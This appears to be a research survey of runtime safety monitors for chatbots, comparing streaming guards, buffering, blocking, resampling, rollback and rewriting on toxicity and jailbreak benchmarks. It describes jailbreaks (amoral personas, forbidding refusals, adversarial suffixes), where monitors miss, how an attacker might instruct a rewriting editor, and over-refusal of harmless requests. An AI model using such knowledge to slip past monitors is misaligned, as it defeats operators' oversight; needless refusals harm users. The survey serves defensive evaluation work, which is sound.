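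In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) measured how repeated checking affects false alarms. A 7-billion-parameter detector trained on complete answers wrongly flagged 6.7% of benign answers when it checked them once, after completion, and 36.8% when it checked after every token. If its errors at each token had been independent, it would have flagged nearly all of these answers, which averaged more than 200 words.

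Unfamiliar input explains much of the increase. Li and colleagues also built the Streaming Content Monitor (SCM), a model of the same size that learned from labels on individual tokens. It too checked after every token, but wrongly flagged only 2.3% of benign answers and still caught 97.2% of harmful ones. A monitor can therefore check frequently without raising many false alarms if its training matches the way the operator uses it. These figures are probably optimistic, because the training and test answers came from the same dataset, FineHarm.

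Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ADTGuard*, found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned several guards and ran them every ten tokens on a set of 1,000 answers. Llama Guard 4's F1 score fell from 92.4 for full answers to 85.5, and the generative Qwen3Guard's fell from 93.4 to 88.1. The streaming Qwen3Guard lost less than a point. SentGuard's score dropped the most, from 92.5 to 82.9, but it was originally trained on cuts at sentence ends, and most ten-token cuts are mid-sentence. When Wei and colleagues ran it at sentence ends on three other test sets, its scores were slightly higher than for full answers.

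An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring more than one flag. The streaming Qwen3Guard raises an alarm only when it flags two tokens in a row. SCM raises one only after flagging *k* tokens anywhere in the answer. When Li and colleagues raised *k* from 1 to 10, the share of alarms that were correct rose from about 84% to 98%, but recall fell from about 99% to 91%.

A high *k* is a poor choice for toxicity. "Get lost", one of the Yuanbao chatbot's replies, has only two words, so a monitor that needs ten harmful tokens to flag a reply would miss it. Without a buffer, the user would also read the first nine harmful tokens of a longer abusive reply.

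Operators can control false alarms better by setting the threshold from the highest score that each acceptable answer reaches at any check, as Schirmer and colleagues did for whole conversations. False-alarm rates should be lower in ordinary use than in these studies, because the test sets contain many borderline answers. Anthropic's latest cascade scores answers while the chatbot writes them, and it would have refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

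### Whether an early alarm is a good one

Researchers disagree about whether a monitor should wait for unsafe text or act on signs that it is coming. They train their monitors on different labels, which partly determine when the monitors raise an alarm.

Li and colleagues treat early alarms as a strength. Their monitor, SCM, stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average, and about half of them within the first 10%. To label its training tokens, the researchers had a language model mark the harmful sentences, then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. This takes little work, but it labels "kitchen" as harmful in a sentence about making poison in a kitchen. A monitor trained this way could learn to react to ordinary words that often appear in harmful answers.

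The labels for the streaming Qwen3Guard are stricter. The developers had several models continue each unsafe answer from every token. They labelled a token as the start of the unsafe text only if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a judge model agreed that the text so far was already unsafe. The judge prevents the monitor from learning to flag a harmless opening just because models often continue it unsafely.

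Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, want the monitor to learn exactly that. Their model, StreamGuard, predicts how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. To train it, they had four models write four continuations each from the same point, and a guard scored the 16 completed answers. The training target is the average score:

risk = (1/16) Σ score(text so far + continuation)

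Suppose an answer begins "People like you are", and 12 of the 16 continuations are abusive. Abusive continuations score 1 and the others score 0, so the target is the average, 0.75, although nothing abusive has appeared yet.

Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with the streaming Qwen3Guard on 813 unsafe answers in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. The 8-billion-parameter version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of the answers by the end of that sentence and missed 4.9%, while the Qwen3Guard of the same size flagged 89.9% by that point and missed 7.9%. A version of Qwen3Guard scored the continuations used to train StreamGuard, so StreamGuard may miss some of the same kinds of unsafe text.

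Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, argue that monitors trained on token labels raise alarms too early. They had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 answers, then recorded where each monitor raised its first alarm. SCM and the streaming Qwen3Guard both raised alarms near the beginning of the answer much more often than unsafe text appeared there. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the monitors reacting to single keywords instead of the passage's meaning.

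This seems to contradict the Qwen3Guard developers' own test, in which nearly 86% of first alarms fell in the sentence that people had marked. But Kavumba and colleagues, who used the same 813 answers, point out that the marked sentence was the first one in 91% of them. A monitor that flagged every answer at its second word would have scored about 91%. Their own measure has the same weakness, since it counts any alarm before the end of the marked sentence as on time, so neither result shows that alarms came only after unsafe text appeared.

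Fang and colleagues' own monitor, NExT-Guard, needs no token labels. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers apply it to a guard model and select the features (typically 32) that best separate unsafe answers from safe ones. As each token arrives, NExT-Guard adds up the activity of these features, weighted by how well each one separates the two groups, and stops the answer if the total passes a threshold.

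NExT-Guard's alarms followed the positions of the marked tokens more closely. But Fang and colleagues compared the overall spread of positions, which could match even if many individual alarms came at the wrong moment. They also chose answers in which the unsafe part was easy to locate. In a separate test of accuracy, NExT-Guard's average F1 score on answers was 84.3, and the next-best streaming monitor's was 77.0. Nearly all of that lead came from one of the three test sets.

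An early alarm does little harm if the answer would have turned abusive anyway, since the user loses only a polite opening. The harm comes from stopping acceptable answers that begin the same way, so the rate of false alarms on safe answers is a better test than timing. By this measure, forecasting did no clear harm. On safe answers from XSTest, a test set built to look harmful, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% and Qwen3Guard 4.6%. Among the mid-sized versions, StreamGuard was slightly worse, at 6.0% compared with 4.9%.

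Careless labels can cause many false alarms. Wei and colleagues trained one version of their monitor, ADTGuard, with every token of a harmful answer labelled harmful, including the innocent opening. It wrongly flagged 137 of 467 safe answers (29%). When they gradually replaced those labels with estimates of where the harm began, it wrongly flagged only 38 (8%), but the number of harmful answers it missed rose from 10 to 31 out of 533.

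A buffer removes much of the need to forecast toxicity. If the software holds back one sentence, the monitor can detect a complete insult and still block it before the user reads it. Forecasting is more useful when the operator shows each word as it is generated, because an alarm at the insulting word would then be too late.

### Checking each token before release

ADTGuard holds back only one token at a time. After the chatbot writes a token, the monitor scores the answer so far, and the software shows the token only if the score is acceptable. Otherwise, generation ends. Like a probe, ADTGuard reads the chatbot's activations, but it is a larger network, with about 15.6 million parameters, and it chooses which four of the chatbot's layers to read for each token.

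Wei and colleagues timed it on Qwen3-8B with a request of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 1,024. The total time rose 12.4%, from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds, or 2.33 ms per token. A user would hardly notice this delay, but the operator might, because each request occupies the processor for longer. The researchers ran one request at a time, so the increase could be different on a busy server.

SentGuard adds an estimated 36 ms to an answer that takes two seconds to write, a smaller proportional delay than ADTGuard's. But SentGuard needs a separate 4-billion-parameter model running alongside the chatbot, so an operator with little spare memory may prefer ADTGuard despite the longer wait.

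A separate model can also be fast enough to check each token as the chatbot writes it. The streaming guards that Kavumba and colleagues timed took between 2.4 and 9.5 ms per decision, which was 24% to 97% of the time that Llama 3 8B needed to write one token. Llama 3 70B is larger and writes more slowly, so no guard needed more than 10% of its time per token.

### Showing text before the check ends

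Some operators show text before they have finished checking it. Microsoft offers this as an option, called Asynchronous Filter, in its Azure OpenAI Service, through which companies use OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud. By default, the service buffers text, runs its content filter and releases the text in chunks. With Asynchronous Filter, users see each token immediately while the filter runs separately.

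Showing users text before the filter has checked it removes all the delay that filtering causes. However, Microsoft's *Announcing key updates to Responsible AI features and content filters* warns customers that signals about violations arrive late, so some harmful text that the default setting would have caught reaches the user. The customer's application can delete the text when the signal arrives, but the user may have already read it. The company that builds the application chooses this setting, and its users may not know about it.

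Developers may choose Asynchronous Filter simply because buffered text looks jerky. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page from the AI SDK toolkit for building AI applications, addresses complaints that text from Azure arrives slowly and in big chunks. It lists switching to Asynchronous Filter as a fix that some users have reported. It also suggests smoothStream, a function that evens out how the application displays the text. Where toxic answers are a concern, smoothStream is the safer fix to try first because it leaves the filter unchanged.

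## What replaces a flagged answer: refusal, a new sample or a rewrite

When a monitor flags an answer, the software has to replace it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet formula, and the draft gives the right formula but adds, "A child could have worked this out." The software can respond in four ways.

| Response | What the software does | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Discards the draft and sends a fixed refusal | No formula |
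| Resampling | Puts the same request to the model again, unchanged | A new answer, with or without an insult |
| Rewriting | Asks a model to fix the draft, sometimes with the monitor's reasons | Probably the formula without the insult |
| Rollback | Deletes only the last stretch of text and continues from there | The original formula with a new ending |

Replacing a flagged answer with a fixed refusal needs no further generation, and the refusal can't be toxic. But a user who asked for a spreadsheet formula doesn't get it, even though the request was harmless. The refusal's wording can also mislead the user. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which tests a guard for text and images, uses a fixed refusal that begins, "I can't help carry out that request." That suits a request for a weapon, but the spreadsheet user would wrongly conclude that the request was at fault. When only the answer is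 toxic, a message such as "Something went wrong with this answer, please try again" would be more accurate.

An operator can respond differently to different flags. The guard in *Guarding with Judgment* sorts answers into four grades. The software publishes answers in the best grade, has the model revise those in the second once, asks the user for more context if the answer is in the third, and refuses if it is in the fourth. SentGuard, the sentence-level guard from Yu and colleagues, outputs a risk level along with its verdict. The software can use the risk level to decide whether to stop the answer, replace the rest with a refusal, or let the chatbot continue with general safety information only. A toxicity defence could similarly rewrite mildly rude answers and block outright abuse.

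### Why trying again often fails

Resampling relies on chance. If each new answer has a probability *q* of being toxic, and the tries are independent, the probability that all *n* of them are toxic is

*qⁿ*

If *q*, the chance that a try is unsafe, is 30%, the chance that three tries are all unsafe is 2.7%. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the same rule in terms of *p*, the probability that a try is safe. The probability of getting at least one safe answer in *K* tries is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ.

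The rule is far too optimistic if the operator uses the chatbot's average toxicity as *q*, because some requests are much riskier than others. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests. For 980 of them, each answer has a 1% chance of being toxic, and for the other 20 the chance is 90%. About 28 of the first answers, or 2.8%, will be toxic. Of these, 18 come from the 20 risky requests, where 90% of retries are toxic too. Even with a perfect monitor, about 16 toxic answers remain after one retry and 15 after two. With the 2.8% average as *q*, the rule would predict fewer than one after a single retry.

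Each try at a given request is an independent draw from the same probabilities. Across all the chatbot's traffic, though, a toxic first answer is evidence that the request is risky, so the next try is more likely than average to be toxic too.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that when a model tries one problem repeatedly, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially, but the average over many problems can shrink much more slowly, as a power of the number of tries, if enough problems have a success rate close to zero. For example, if the chance of a safe answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests, the share of requests with no safe answer after *n* tries is 1/(*n* + 1). Nine tries would then leave 10% of requests without a safe answer, compared with 0.2% if every request had a 50% chance.

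Models tend to respond to a given prompt in the same way each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports running each prompt five times, with a different random seed each time. At a temperature of 1 (temperature sets how random the choice of words is), between 12% and 24% of prompts, depending on the model, got a mixture of refusals and compliant answers, and the rest got the same result all five times. However, the model reliably refused most of the prompts, and those never need a retry. The prompts that produce flagged answers probably include more borderline cases, so retrying may work somewhat better on them than these percentages suggest.

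### Rolling back with CARE

Rollback keeps the part of the answer that has already passed, so it can work while the user is reading. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested several versions of it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using BeaverTails, a dataset for testing the safety and quality of answers. A 13-billion-parameter classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark judged whether the answers were harmful in general, rather than toxic. With no defence, it labelled 12.28% of them harmful.

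CARE keeps the latest 40 tokens in a buffer and has a guard model check the answer every 20 tokens. If the guard finds the text unsafe, the software deletes the buffer, restores the model's internal state to what it was 40 tokens earlier, and generates 40 new tokens. It tries up to five times. If the text is still unsafe after that, the software lets the answer continue, although Hu and colleagues suggest that a refusal would be a safer last resort.

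Replacing flagged passages by plain resampling reduced the harmful response rate only from 12.28% to 10.06%. Independent tries would have done much better. Even if half of all new passages were unsafe, five tries would leave only 3% of the flagged passages without a safe replacement. But each try starts from the same request and the same opening, so if one is unsafe, the others tend to be too.

Changing the text that the model continues from worked much better. In the version that Hu and colleagues call introspection, the software gives the model the request and its draft and prompts it to write a brief self-criticism beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized". The software then puts this self-criticism at the start of the new buffer, and the model continues from it. The harmful response rate fell to 4.53%.

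| What happens after a rollback | Harmful answers | Quality | Average wait in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain resampling | 10.06% | 58.3 | 66.2 |
| The guard's scores steer word choice | 6.59% | 56.2 | 61.1 |
| The software inserts the apology phrase | 6.09% | 55.2 | 54.2 |
| The model criticises its draft, with no set phrase | 5.79% | 54.7 | 58.3 |
| Contrastive decoding at full strength | 4.57% | 49.6 | 57.7 |
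| The model criticises its draft, starting with the phrase | 4.53% | 56.0 | 57.1 |

(Quality is a win rate against answers from GPT-4o, with GPT-4o as the judge. The wait is 40 tokens before the first text appears, plus 40 for each rollback.)

The fixed phrase alone accounted for most of the reduction, and its wording made little difference. When Hu and colleagues replaced the apology with "...wait", the harmful response rate was 4.44%. A slightly higher temperature also helped, but a very high one made results worse.

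A drawback is that the self-criticism becomes part of the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to make a walkway slippery. The answer suggests sprinkling water, apologises, and then explains how to make a walkway less slippery. Another answer contains three apologies. If the software deleted an insult before showing the answer, the user would read an apology for something they hadn't seen.

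The 4.53% is probably too low, because the same HarmBench classifier served as both guard and judge. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* provides a better test, in which the streaming Qwen3Guard guards the chatbot model Qwen3-4B while two other models judge the answers.

| Judge | Mode | Safe answers without CARE | Safe answers with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Direct answer | 47.5% | 85.7% |
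| WildGuard | Direct answer | 64.7% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | Reasoning first | 43.8% | 72.0% |
| WildGuard | Reasoning first | 59.0% | 88.9% |

WildGuard comes from a different developer, so agreement between Qwen models doesn't fully explain the improvement. Qwen3-235B still rated more than a quarter of the answers unsafe when the chatbot reasoned first. CARE also raised the quality score in both modes, from 50.0 to 66.4 in one and from 58.1 to 67.8 in the other, likely because many of the original answers were harmful and the judge preferred safe replacements.

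### More retries or a larger buffer

An operator who can accept a longer wait could allow more retries or delete more text each time. Hu and colleagues tried both with the introspection method. When they kept the buffer at 20 tokens and raised the maximum number of retries from 1 to 28, the harmful response rate levelled off near 4.5%. When they allowed only one retry and enlarged the buffer from 20 to 60 tokens, the rate fell to about 1%. Quality declined gradually in both cases.

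A larger buffer probably works better because it removes more of the text that led to the harmful passage. Suppose an answer starts with the sneer "Since you clearly didn't read the manual" and turns openly abusive 40 tokens later. A 20-token rollback deletes the abuse but leaves the sneer, so every new try has to continue from it, while a 60-token rollback deletes both. Xu and colleagues give the same reason for using rollback in SafeSpec, arguing that returning to an earlier point raises *p*, the chance that the next try is safe, whereas more tries from the same point leave *p* unchanged.

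The 1% rate came with a long average wait of 120 tokens. By the paper's formula, that wait with a 60-token buffer means about one rollback per answer, although only one answer in eight was harmful without a defence. Either the guard often flagged harmless text, or the software rolled back the harmful answers many times. If false alarms were the cause, the method changed many answers that needed no correction.

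### One intervention without further checks

Repeated checks require a lot of computation, so Hu and colleagues also tested a version that intervenes only once. The guard checks the answer until it flags a problem. The software then rolls back once, applies the intervention to everything the model writes from that point on, and runs no more checks. This is close to one-shot regeneration, except that the user keeps the opening of the original answer.

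They tested it with contrastive decoding, a method that uses a second model as a bad example. The second model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B without safety training, with instructions to be disrespectful and dishonest. Before the main model picks each token, the software computes

new score = main model's score − *α* × second model's score

where *α* sets the strength. Suppose a sentence begins "You are such a", and the main model scores "fool" at 3 and "beginner" at 2.5, while the second model scores them at 5 and 2. With an *α* of 0, "fool" stays ahead, and the method is just plain resampling. With an *α* of 1, the scores become −2 and 0.5, so "beginner" is more likely.

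| Strength *α* | Harmful answers, repeated checks | Harmful answers, single intervention | Quality, repeated checks | Quality, single intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain resampling) | 10.06% | 10.72% | 58.3 | 57.4 |
| 0.25 | 9.76% | 10.72% | 56.9 | 57.3 |
| 0.5 | 9.17% | 9.53% | 57.7 | 57.8 |
| 0.75 | 7.32% | 9.57% | 54.5 | 51.0 |
| 1 | 4.57% | 3.54% | 49.6 | 45.4 |

Repeated checks did better at the first four strengths, but the single intervention did better at full strength. It also cut the average wait from between 58 and 66 tokens to about 40. (The true saving is probably a little smaller. Every answer waits 40 tokens and one with a rollback waits 80, so if 12% of answers have a rollback, the average should be about 45.)

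Hu and colleagues conclude that one strong, consistent intervention can be more robust than repeated weaker ones. But both versions used the same strength in each row, so the more important difference is how much text the intervention covers. With repeated checks, contrastive decoding affects only the 40 tokens in the buffer. The ordinary model then continues answering the same request and may return to the harmful content. The single intervention affects every later token, which at full strength seems to make up for the lost checks. At lower strengths, the altered model is still likely to write something harmful, and no check catches it.

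The 3.54% may also reflect garbled answers that the classifier counted as safe. When Hu and colleagues applied full-strength contrastive decoding to every token of every answer, quality fell almost to zero. The single intervention keeps a quality score of 45.4 because it leaves most answers unchanged, but the altered part of a flagged answer may be barely usable. The HarmBench classifier is instructed not to count vague or very short instances of harm, so garbled text could pass as safe. The result is therefore weak evidence for skipping the second check, especially as it appeared at only one of the five strengths.

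Using contrastive decoding on every answer was also less safe than using it only after an alarm, with a harmful response rate of 6.55% compared with 4.57%. The monitor therefore improved both safety and quality by limiting contrastive decoding to the answers it flagged.

### Rewriting compared with blocking

Rollback requires access to the generating model's internal state. Operators who rent a model can still rewrite a complete answer, because that takes only another request to a model. Guan and colleagues compared rewriting with blocking for a model that had lost much of its safety training.

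The researchers first made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct safer with DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Further training on ordinary, harmless instructions then raised the average success rate of two jailbreaks from 5.8% to 50.0%. One jailbreak tells the model to play an amoral character, and the other forbids the usual phrases of refusal. The rolling probe, which the researchers had found to be a fairly accurate monitor, then scored the finished answers. The software either replaced each flagged answer with a fixed refusal or had a model rewrite it once.

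| Response to a flag | Successful attacks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 10.8% |
| Blocking | 4.2% | 12.4% |
| Rewriting | 4.2% | 12.0% |

Blocking and rewriting let through the same number of attacks, probably because the probe had missed most of the harmful answers that remained, and neither method can fix an answer that isn't flagged. The difference in over-refusal is negligible, amounting to a single prompt if the researchers used the same 250 harmless prompts as in their other tests. Blocking and rewriting were also equally effective before the extra training, when both cut successful attacks from 5.8% to 2.1%.

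The rewriting instruction helps explain why the results are so similar. It tells the model to act as a safety editor and to treat the request and the draft as untrusted data, not as instructions. If the draft gives real help with a harmful request, the editor must replace it with a short refusal and, where useful, a safe alternative. Otherwise, it should keep the useful content. The rewrite of a successful attack is therefore another refusal. An operator worried about toxicity would need a different instruction, because this one doesn't mention insults. An editor that followed it closely might keep both the spreadsheet formula and the remark about the child.

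Blocking flagged answers was more dependable than rewriting them. Blocking reduced successful attacks on all three target models, while the benefit of rewriting varied by model and was clearest on the largest one. This makes sense, because a weak model can misread the draft it is editing or obey the jailbreak in it. Regenerating answers with stronger steering, which changes the model's activations as it writes, was even less reliable, and at some thresholds it made attacks more successful.

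These tests don't show how much computation a probe usually saves, because the probe had to re-read the answers through its own, larger model. The attacks also weren't designed to get around the defence. Someone who knew about the editor could put instructions for it in the request, and the tests didn't measure how often that would work.

### What regeneration does for false alarms

If blocking stops attacks as well as rewriting does, the main reason to regenerate is to avoid losing good answers. When a good answer is flagged by mistake, blocking leaves the user without an answer, but regenerating may still give them what they asked for. SafeSpec uses regeneration this way, giving the model another chance to identify a request as harmless.

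SafeSpec builds on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text quickly and a large model checks it. In the main test, Qwen3-1.7B drafted each segment, Qwen3-32B scored the segment's quality, and a small classifier used the large model's activations to score its safety. If a segment looks unsafe, the software deletes it and inserts a reflection prompt, a sentence telling the model to check the text for harm and refuse if it finds any. The small model then writes 20 candidates for the next segment, and the software keeps the one with the highest safety score.

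Xu and colleagues tested this with seven kinds of jailbreak, and measured over-refusal with the harmless prompts in XSTest.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 1% |
| 20 candidates, no reflection prompt | 44% | 6% |
| Reflection prompt, one candidate | 27% | 8% |
| Reflection prompt and 20 candidates | 7% | 10% |
| Refusal at the classifier's first alarm | 1% | 73% |
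| Separate guard on the full answer, then refusal | 2% | 22% |

The second row also suggests that unchanged retries work poorly. If each candidate had even a 10% chance of being safe, 20 candidates would include a safe one 88% of the time. Yet drawing 20 stopped only about a third of the attacks that had succeeded. For many prompts, safe continuations must have been rarer than 10%, or the classifier must have picked the wrong candidate. The reflection prompt makes safe continuations more common, so extra candidates become more useful. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the full method similarly reduced successful attacks from 51% to 7%, with over-refusal of 12%.

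The fairest comparison for over-refusal is between 10% and 22%. The much higher 73% is hard to reconcile with the paper's average of 0.32 alarms per XSTest prompt. If the software refuses at the first alarm, alarms could cause refusals on at most 32% of prompts. The 22% also depends on the guard. Xu and colleagues used the smallest Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion parameters, to represent an operator with little spare memory. A better guard would probably raise fewer false alarms, so regeneration would have fewer to correct.

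SafeSpec lost fewer answers than the guard but let more attacks succeed, 7% compared with 2%. An operator might reasonably prefer refusals for bomb-making instructions, but the trade-off is easier to justify for toxicity, because an occasional insult does less damage. The slowdown mostly affects attackers. Thanks to speculative decoding, SafeSpec ran about twice as fast as the undefended model on ordinary benchmarks, but it ran at 0.87 times that model's speed on jailbreaks, which set off an average of 3.8 alarms each.

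### Revising toxic text

In these tests, the best answer to an attack was usually a refusal. But when a model gives a toxic answer to a harmless request, a good answer exists, and the draft may already contain most of it. Earlier research on toxicity directly studied correcting such drafts.

Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, trained one GPT-2 model to rewrite text generated by another. To make training examples, they generated several continuations of the same prompt, scored their toxicity with Perspective, and paired more toxic continuations with less toxic ones. They favoured pairs in which toxicity fell a lot but the wording changed little, so the rewriting model learned to remove the toxic part and keep the rest.

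The corrector revised each text up to three times. On non-toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 52.0% to 2.6%, while the text remained almost as fluent. If every prompt carried the same risk, the chance per text would have fallen from about 2.9% to 0.1%. On text from the much larger GPT-3, the same corrector reduced the chance from 18.2% to 2.5%. A rewriter can therefore be far smaller than the chatbot, at least for short continuations like these. But Perspective supplied both the training scores and the final grades, so this test is partly circular.

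Telling the corrector what kind of toxicity to remove helped a little more. When Welleck and colleagues added a note such as "decrease toxicity in profanity", based on Perspective's more detailed scores, the figure fell from 2.6% to 2.0%.

General chatbots can revise their own text without such training, though less reliably. *On the Intersection of Self-Correction and Trust in Language Models* (Krishna, 2023) asked GPT-3.5 to complete difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, then to rate how toxic its sentence was and write a less toxic one. One revision reduced average toxicity from 0.31 to 0.18 at a low temperature and from 0.27 to 0.17 at a higher one. The scores included the prompt, which the model had to repeat, so they understate how much the model's own words improved. One score stayed above 0.7 after seven revisions because the prompt itself contained an obscene insult.

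About 70% of the texts became less toxic after the first revision, but about 10% became more toxic. The share that got worse grew with further revisions, while most of the improvement came in the first few. Krishna calls this "self-doubt", since a model asked to improve an acceptable sentence may make it worse. Some of the increases in toxicity may have been too small for a reader to notice. Krishna had the model revise every text, including acceptable ones. A monitor that sends only flagged answers for revision would avoid some of this damage.

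In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) provide more recent evidence on feedback. Their company's product scores answers on eight qualities, including safety, fairness, accuracy and transparency. Of 4,276 answers from four commercial models, 426 scored below 7 out of 10 overall. The researchers retried each of these up to three times, using three methods.

| Method | Answers that reached the threshold | Same, on five qualities only | Usefulness, from 1 to 5 |
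|---|---|---|---|
| The same model retries without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| The same model revises with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| A separate safety-trained model rewrites with feedback | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

(The third column leaves out transparency, accountability and inclusivity, which nearly all answers failed.)

The separate rewriter's answers nearly always passed the monitor, but they were 22.3% less useful than the originals, which had averaged 4.70 for usefulness. Feedback to the original model preserved usefulness and got more answers over the threshold than plain retries did. However, the average final score was no higher with feedback (6.71) than without it (6.72), which makes the improvement less clear. Some plain retries may also have passed only because the scores vary, since an answer that scores 6.9 needs only a slightly higher rating to pass.

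These figures are weak evidence about toxicity. Only 0.9% of the original answers failed on safety and 3.3% on fairness, so most revisions addressed other problems. The company also used its own score to flag answers, guide the revisions and grade the results. Even by that score, revision with feedback made 21 of the 426 answers worse, about 5%.

Krishna's and RAIL Guard's results suggest that the software should keep the first draft until it has scored the revision. If the revision scores worse, the software can discard it and try again or send a refusal.

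## Self-monitoring and external monitors tested side by side

Most studies of runtime checks test only one kind of monitor, and their figures are hard to compare because the models, prompts and graders differ. A fair comparison would give both monitors the same prompts, treat flagged answers the same way and have an independent judge grade the results. The closest thing to such a test for toxicity is a small experiment from June 2024.

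### Ling and Chen's experiment

Ling and Chen tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3-8B, and Vicuna 7B, an early open chat model. Newer models have long since replaced all four, so the figures don't show how often a current chatbot would be toxic. Ling and Chen took about 1,200 prompts labelled as challenging in RealToxicityPrompts and set aside 200 for the test.

Each answer was judged either by the model itself or by Perspective, with the usual threshold of 0.5. If an answer was flagged, the software prompted the model to write a non-toxic answer to the same prompt and delivered the new answer without checking it. Perspective then graded every answer the user would have seen.

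Ling and Chen also tested a harder condition, in which the prompt included examples of compliance. The table gives the toxicity probability of the delivered answers.

| Model | Prompts | No defence | Self-monitoring | External monitor | Trained system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Plain | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 8.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna 7B | Plain | 27.5% | 23.5% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
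| Llama-3-8B | Plain | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | With examples | 45.0% | 26.5% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | With examples | 14.0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | With examples | 47.5% | 30.0% | 11.0% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | With examples | 0.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The external monitor did at least as well as self-monitoring in every row, but part of its lead comes from the test's design. Perspective was both the monitor and the judge, so by definition it caught every toxic first answer. Ling and Chen acknowledge this and say the external monitor might do worse under a stricter definition of toxicity.

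Some of the gaps are also too small to mean much, because one answer in 200 is 0.5%. GPT-4o's rates of 2.0% and 0.0% on plain prompts represent four toxic answers and none. A defence with a true rate of 1.5% would produce no toxic answers in 200 about one time in 20. Self-monitoring removed only eight of Vicuna's 55 toxic answers on plain prompts, which could easily be chance. The gaps are much larger in the harder condition, where GPT-3.5 delivered 53 toxic answers with self-monitoring and none with the external monitor.

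Llama-3 gave no toxic answers without a defence. With self-monitoring, it gave five on plain prompts and 24 in the harder condition because its checks repeated toxic words, so these figures are little evidence of whether it can recognise toxicity.

Ling and Chen report no refusal rates, so some of the improvement may consist of refusals.

### Missed answers and failed regenerations

The shared threshold weakens the comparison, but it makes it possible to estimate how often regeneration fails. If Perspective flags every answer that it would later grade as toxic, any toxic answer left under the external monitor must come from a failed regeneration. Vicuna gave 55 toxic answers to plain prompts without a defence and 10 with the external monitor. About 18% of its flagged answers (10 of 55) were thus still toxic after one regeneration, even though the software had prompted Vicuna for a non-toxic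 answer. With so few answers, the true share could be from about 10% to 30%.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many toxic answers self-monitoring caught. If *r* is the share of toxic answers that the model flags and *f* is the share of regenerations that fail, then

toxic answers delivered = toxic first answers × (1 − *r* + *r* × *f*)

*r* is 1 for the external monitor, so its result gives *f*. Putting that *f* into the self-monitoring result gives *r* for self-monitoring. For Vicuna on plain prompts, self-monitoring removed 8 answers where a perfect monitor would have removed 45, so *r* is 8/45, or about 18%. By coincidence, *f* is also 18%. The table leaves out cases with fewer than 20 toxic first answers.

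| Model and prompts | Toxic first answers | Regenerations that failed | Toxic answers that self-monitoring caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, plain | 55 | 18% | 18% |
| Vicuna, with examples | 95 | 23% | 48% |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 28 | 14% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5, with examples | 90 | 0% | 41% |

On these estimates, self-monitoring failed mainly at detection. GPT-3.5 could write an acceptable answer every time Perspective flagged a toxic one, but it seems to have flagged fewer than half of its toxic answers itself. The examples of compliance may have influenced its check as well as its answer, if both took place in the same conversation. Self-attribution bias could have had a similar effect.

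These estimates are approximate because they assume that each run started from similar answers, but the runs evidently used fresh ones. Llama-3's average toxicity on plain prompts rose from 0.103 to 0.115 under the external monitor, although its first run contained no answers for the monitor to replace. The catch rates may also be too low. If other models repeated toxic words in their checks, as Llama-3 did, some answers they correctly flagged would still count as toxic.

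### The trained system prompt

The last column of the results is for a defence with no monitor. Ling and Chen used one model to rewrite prompts to make them more likely to provoke toxic answers, and another to work out what had helped the chatbot resist them. They added these lessons to the chatbot's system prompt and repeated the process for up to four rounds. After these rounds, the defence needs one model call per answer, whereas the external monitor needs up to two, plus a call to Perspective.

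The trained prompt beat self-monitoring in seven of the eight rows and tied in the other. On plain prompts it also gave lower average toxicity than the external monitor for all four models. This is plausible because a system prompt affects every answer, while a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 leaves an answer that scores 0.4 unchanged.

The monitor's advantage may be smaller on unfamiliar prompts, since its training prompts came from the same dataset as the test prompts. Perspective also both sorted the training answers and graded the results. An operator can combine the two approaches by using a monitor to check answers written under a better system prompt.

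### A test that self-evaluation won

Brown and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. They attacked the models with 100 harmful instructions followed by adversarial suffixes, which are gibberish-looking strings that a search program finds to make a model comply. Vicuna answered 4% of the harmful instructions without the suffixes and 95% with them.

A judge then labelled each exchange safe or unsafe, and the software replaced the answer with a refusal if the label was unsafe. When Vicuna judged its own answers without seeing the request, no attacks succeeded. Attacks succeeded 56% of the time when the judge was Microsoft's Azure service, 60% with Perspective and 86% with OpenAI's moderation service.

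Llama Guard 2 did much better than the commercial services but worse than ordinary models on most attacked text. The table gives F1 scores for judges that saw both the request and the answer.

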